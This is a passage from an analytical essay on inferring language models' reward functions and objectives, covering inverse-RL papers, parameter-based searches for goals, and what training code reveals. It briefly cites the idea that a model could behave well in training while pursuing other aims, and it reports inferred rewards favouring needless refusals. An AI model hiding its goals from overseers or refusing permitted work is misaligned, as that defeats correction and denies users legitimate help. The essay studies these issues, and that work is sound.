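Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this kind of inference in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward in place of human judges, so the true reward was known. They collected text from each model before and after training, then fitted a new reward model to score the later text above the earlier text by a wide margin, with a doubled penalty when it scored the later text lower.

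In the first version of the paper, the best rewards inferred over 30 passes through the data separated toxic from non-toxic text with an accuracy of 80.4% for the smaller model and 78.2% for the larger. With the same settings, accuracy for the smaller model ranged from below 30% to above 80%. On a balanced test, 30% accuracy means that the reward usually scores the toxic text higher. An observer without labels wouldn't know which pass to trust. The abstract of a later version gives accuracies of up to 85%, but its results section reports 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

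The later version also used the inferred rewards to train the starting models again. This cut the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to about 6.2%, while training with the true reward cut it to 6.7%. The larger model is a weaker test, because even the true reward only reduced its probability of toxic output from 23.7% to 22.2%.

The fitting process produced 60 different reward models for the smaller language model. Eight of them classified text about equally well but scored it differently, some mainly by penalising toxic text and others mainly by rewarding non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues call this non-identifiability "a strength", because each reward could reflect a different human preference and a practitioner can choose among them. But the language model had learned from a single classifier, so the rewards vary because the data don't determine which one it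 was trained on, and any choice among them would be the practitioner's own. Some of the differences may also have no effect on training. A reward of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text differs only by a constant from a reward of 0 and −10, so RLHF would produce the same model from both.

### Narrower answers and better classifiers

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Their reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model. They begin with a broad distribution over the weights and update it with pairs of responses, assuming that the trained model's response in each pair probably has the higher reward. On the toxicity task, the inferred reward ranked the pairs correctly 75.2% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the helpfulness task, the figures were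 72.5% and 72.9%.

Bou and colleagues process the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution that the previous round produced. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the covariance, which falls as the distribution narrows. In the toxicity task with the smaller model, it was −196 with a single round of inference and −897 with five, while accuracy barely changed (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that the five rounds make the reward more identifiable.

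There are two reasons to doubt this. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so splitting them into rounds can't remove an ambiguity. The change is also smaller than it looks. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B's internal representation, the geometric mean of the weights' variances fell only from about 0.91 to 0.65.

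Their approximation can also produce false confidence, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change together in the data, so that only the sum of their weights matters. Each weight starts with a variance of 1, and the data measure the sum with a variance of 1/99. The data contain no information about the difference between the weights, so its variance should stay at 2, but the best independent approximation gives 0.02.

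The retraining test in the same paper is more persuasive. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, and the text remained fluent.

Concentrating on difficult cases can also reduce the ambiguity. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They prove that these stricter requirements shrink the set of possible rewards, but the smaller set may not contain the true reward. A detoxified model will occasionally write the more toxic response of a pair, and any method that requires that response to rank higher rules out the true reward.

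Their results also show that an inferred reward can be better at classifying toxic text but further from the true reward. The version that classified best had an F1 score of 0.802 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.760 for the corresponding standard method. Patel and colleagues also measured each inferred reward's distance from the true one, after adjusting for differences in shift and scale, on a range from 0 to 2. The distance was 0.822 for the best classifier and 0.709 for the standard method. Patel and colleagues write that the best classifier had the smallest distance, but in their results table the smallest, 0.628, belongs to a version that used the true toxicity labels to find its mistakes. An observer of an unknown reward wouldn't have those labels. In a retraining test, their method reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

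In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the RLHF formula more directly. They train a network to distinguish one response by the trained model from four by the starting model. The best possible network would score each response by the logarithm in the formula, which measures how much more likely training made that response, plus a number that depends only on the prompt.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The inferred rewards agreed with the true ones on 83.8% to 87.8% of comparisons, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but only one of the five reaches it in the results.) Models retrained on the inferred rewards behaved much like the originals, winning 45.8% to 49.2% of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. So a reward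 that disagrees with the true one on about one comparison in seven can still produce a model that behaves almost the same. Beigi and colleagues accept this because they want a reward that explains the change in behaviour, which need not be the exact one used in training.

The observers also split the inferred reward into features, and found 22 that inflated the scores of long-winded answers and 19 that inflated the scores of needless refusals. Finding these features required roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour. The features come from the network that the observers trained, so the language model itself may not use them.

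All four papers check their answers against the reward used in training, so they test whether the training objective, or at least the reward within it, can be inferred. The three papers from 2025 and 2026 also describe the result as what the model has "internalized", which is a claim about the model's own goal, and that goal can differ from the training objective. Suppose the classifier used for the reward penalises insults in every language, but all the training prompts are in English, and the model learns to be polite only in English. An observer who studied its answers to Spanish prompts would infer a reward that is indifferent to Spanish insults, which would describe the model fairly but be wrong about the classifier.

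### Looking for a goal in the parameters

*High-level interpretability*, a 2023 forum post, argues that researchers can't infer the model's own goal with confidence from behaviour alone, partly because a model might behave well in training while having other aims. The post treats an internal objective as something the model uses to select its actions, so researchers would have to look for it inside the network.

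*Trying to isolate objectives*, another forum post, describes an attempt to do this by comparing parameters. The experimenter trained a small reinforcement-learning model on reward A long enough that it should have learned its environment well, then trained it on a different reward, B, in the same environment. If the model had already learned the environment, the second stage should mainly have changed its objective, and the parameter changes should have shown where the objective was stored.

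The experimenter concluded that this reasoning was wrong because it assumes that the model works out what to do as it goes along, from its knowledge and its objective. If the network stores a policy directly, the second stage has to change the policy too, and both changes are mixed in the parameters. The model may also reorganise what it knows about the environment.

As a remedy, the experimenter subtracted the change from the model trained on A, hoping the result would avoid reward B. Subtraction was likely to damage the model's skills, so they retrained it briefly on A. The retrained model showed no visible tendency to avoid B. They reasoned that reversing a change in the parameters need not reverse its effect. The post reports no figures, so it's hard to tell how large a tendency the test could have detected.

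Retraining on A could also have removed the effect. Suppose a model has one parameter w, reward A is −(w − 2)² and reward B is −(w − 5)². Training on A ends at w = 2. One gradient step on B, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves w to 2.6, so subtracting that change from the original w gives 1.4. The model now does worse on B, as intended, with a reward of −12.96 instead of −9. But further training on A returns w to 2 and the reward on B to −9.

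The post suggests training copies of the model on many different second rewards and averaging the changes, so that the irrelevant changes cancel out. However, the changes in the objective differ from copy to copy, so they could cancel out too. Side effects of further training that all the copies share would remain. The experimenter also came to think they should have defined an objective more carefully before looking for one. The model might only have a pointer to a reward signal in its environment, or a collection of habits triggered by different situations.

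### Reading the loss in the code

The experimenter chose both rewards and so didn't have to infer the training objective. Anyone else with the source code can look it up, because a typical training script has a line that defines the loss. Reconstructing the loss from millions of updates seems perverse when we could read that line.

A defender of the IRL theorems can reply that the theorems already assume the observer knows the whole policy. In his forum post *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong calls this black-box knowledge, meaning a full map from an agent's inputs to its outputs, which lets us predict what the agent will do in any circumstances. A training script is a compact way of writing such a map. If we use the script only to determine which update follows from each training state, we learn nothing that the theorems didn't already assume, so all the ambiguities remain.

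Two scripts for the one-parameter model illustrate the reply. The first loads the two examples, computes the average squared error, differentiates it and subtracts 0.1 times the derivative from w. The second adds 1.1 − 0.5w to w in a single line. Apart from rounding errors, both make the same updates from every starting point, so an observer who sees only the updates must draw the same conclusions from both.

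But code can also give us what Armstrong calls white-box knowledge, which, unlike black-box knowledge, covers the agent's internal structure. The longer script differentiates a function and uses the derivative to determine the update. We can confirm this by changing the target of the second example from 4 to 5. The gradient becomes 5w − 13, and training moves w toward 2.6 instead of 2.2. The one-line script has no examples to change. Similarly, we can detect an optimizer that ignores its loss, like the planners that ignore their reward, by giving it a different loss and checking whether its updates change. The original process's policy can't provide this information, because the edited script is a different process.

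Armstrong's third level, structured white-box knowledge, also includes what the parts mean, such as which part represents the agent's preferences. This is harder to get from code, which would run the same if an engineer renamed the variable "loss" to "score". We can trace which function drives the updates, but that doesn't settle whether to call that function the objective.

### What the code leaves open

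For ordinary training, the code shows which function's gradient the process computes, which removes most of the ambiguity in separating the optimizer from the objective. Someone who reads the sign-descent script will see 50x² + y²/2, where the updates alone suggested |x| + |y|, and can check whether an engineer wrote "lower L" or "raise −L".

The line of code that defines the loss may still be hard to interpret. In RLHF, the loss depends on a reward model that may have billions of parameters. Anyone with the code and those parameters can compute the score of any response, but individual scores don't show which kinds of response get high scores in general.

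In reinforcement learning, the function in that line may not be what training improves. Programs for REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method described earlier, commonly define the loss as minus the logarithm of an action's probability, multiplied by the reward that followed. Its purpose is to make the computer calculate the right gradient. If the robot at π = 0.5 goes to the dock at once, this loss is −9 × ln 0.5 = 6.2 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. Neither number is the expected return, and the two rewards lead to the same updates on average.

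The code also shows details that have no effect on the updates, such as the constant 12.5 in the one-parameter loss. In plain gradient descent, the loss value often serves only to track progress. The constant would matter if the script also acted on that value, for example by stopping when the loss fell below 0.5.

Other lines can make the process do something other than minimise the loss. Engineers often clip gradients, limiting their size so that an unusual example can't cause an enormous step. Suppose the one-parameter script draws one example at a time and limits each gradient to between −1 and 1. Anywhere from w = 2.125 to w = 2.5, the first example's gradient becomes −1 and the second's becomes 1, so the average update is zero. The loss in the code still has its only minimum at 2.2, but the average update doesn't move w towards it, even from 2.5, where the loss is over 50% higher.

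Weight decay raises a similar problem. In the earlier example, we can see from the code whether the engineer wrote a separate line that shrinks w or added w²/4 to the loss. If there is a separate line, the process comes to rest at w = 2, but we can't tell from the code whether its objective is L, which it doesn't minimise, or L + w²/4, which appears nowhere in the script.

### Objectives as causes and as descriptions

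The objective is L if "objective" means the part of the process that drives the updates (the causal reading), but L + w²/4 is better if it means a compact summary of what the process does (the descriptive reading). The table compares the two readings for several processes.

| Process | Function that the code differentiates | Function whose descent summarises the average updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | L | L |
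| Gradient descent with a separate line for weight decay | L | L + w²/4 |
| One example at a time, with clipping | The loss on that example | A function that is flat from 2.125 to 2.5 |
| One line that adds 1.1 − 0.5w | None | L |
| Two models trained against each other | A different loss for each model | None |

On the causal reading, an objective is something we can find and test. This reading excludes the optimizer that replays stored updates, however well L describes them, and it doesn't attribute a shared aim to the two opposing models. It also fits what researchers do when they look for a model's own goal inside its network. But it makes the objective depend on programming choices that don't affect training. If an engineer replaces automatic differentiation with a hand-written formula for the gradient, the process loses its objective on this reading, even though every update stays the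 same.

The descriptive reading gives the same answer for any two processes that make the same updates. It can also be applied where there is no code to read, as with the brain's learning rules, which Bredenberg and Savin discuss. On this view, the objective needn't be part of the algorithm. An onlooker could calculate it from the algorithm's parts, much as an engineer calculates a bridge's centre of gravity. But many summaries may fit the same updates, including twice L with half the learning rate, and the onlooker has to choose between them. Neither reading requires the process to adapt when its updates have different effects, so having an objective in either sense doesn't make it an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

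The readings support different predictions, and relying on only one can lead to mistakes. In the weight-decay example, an engineer who knows only that the code differentiates L will expect training to end at 2.2, but it ends at 2. One who knows only that the process descends L + w²/4 will expect the resting point to stay at 2 if the loss in the code is doubled, but it moves to about 2.1 because the separate line for weight decay is unchanged.
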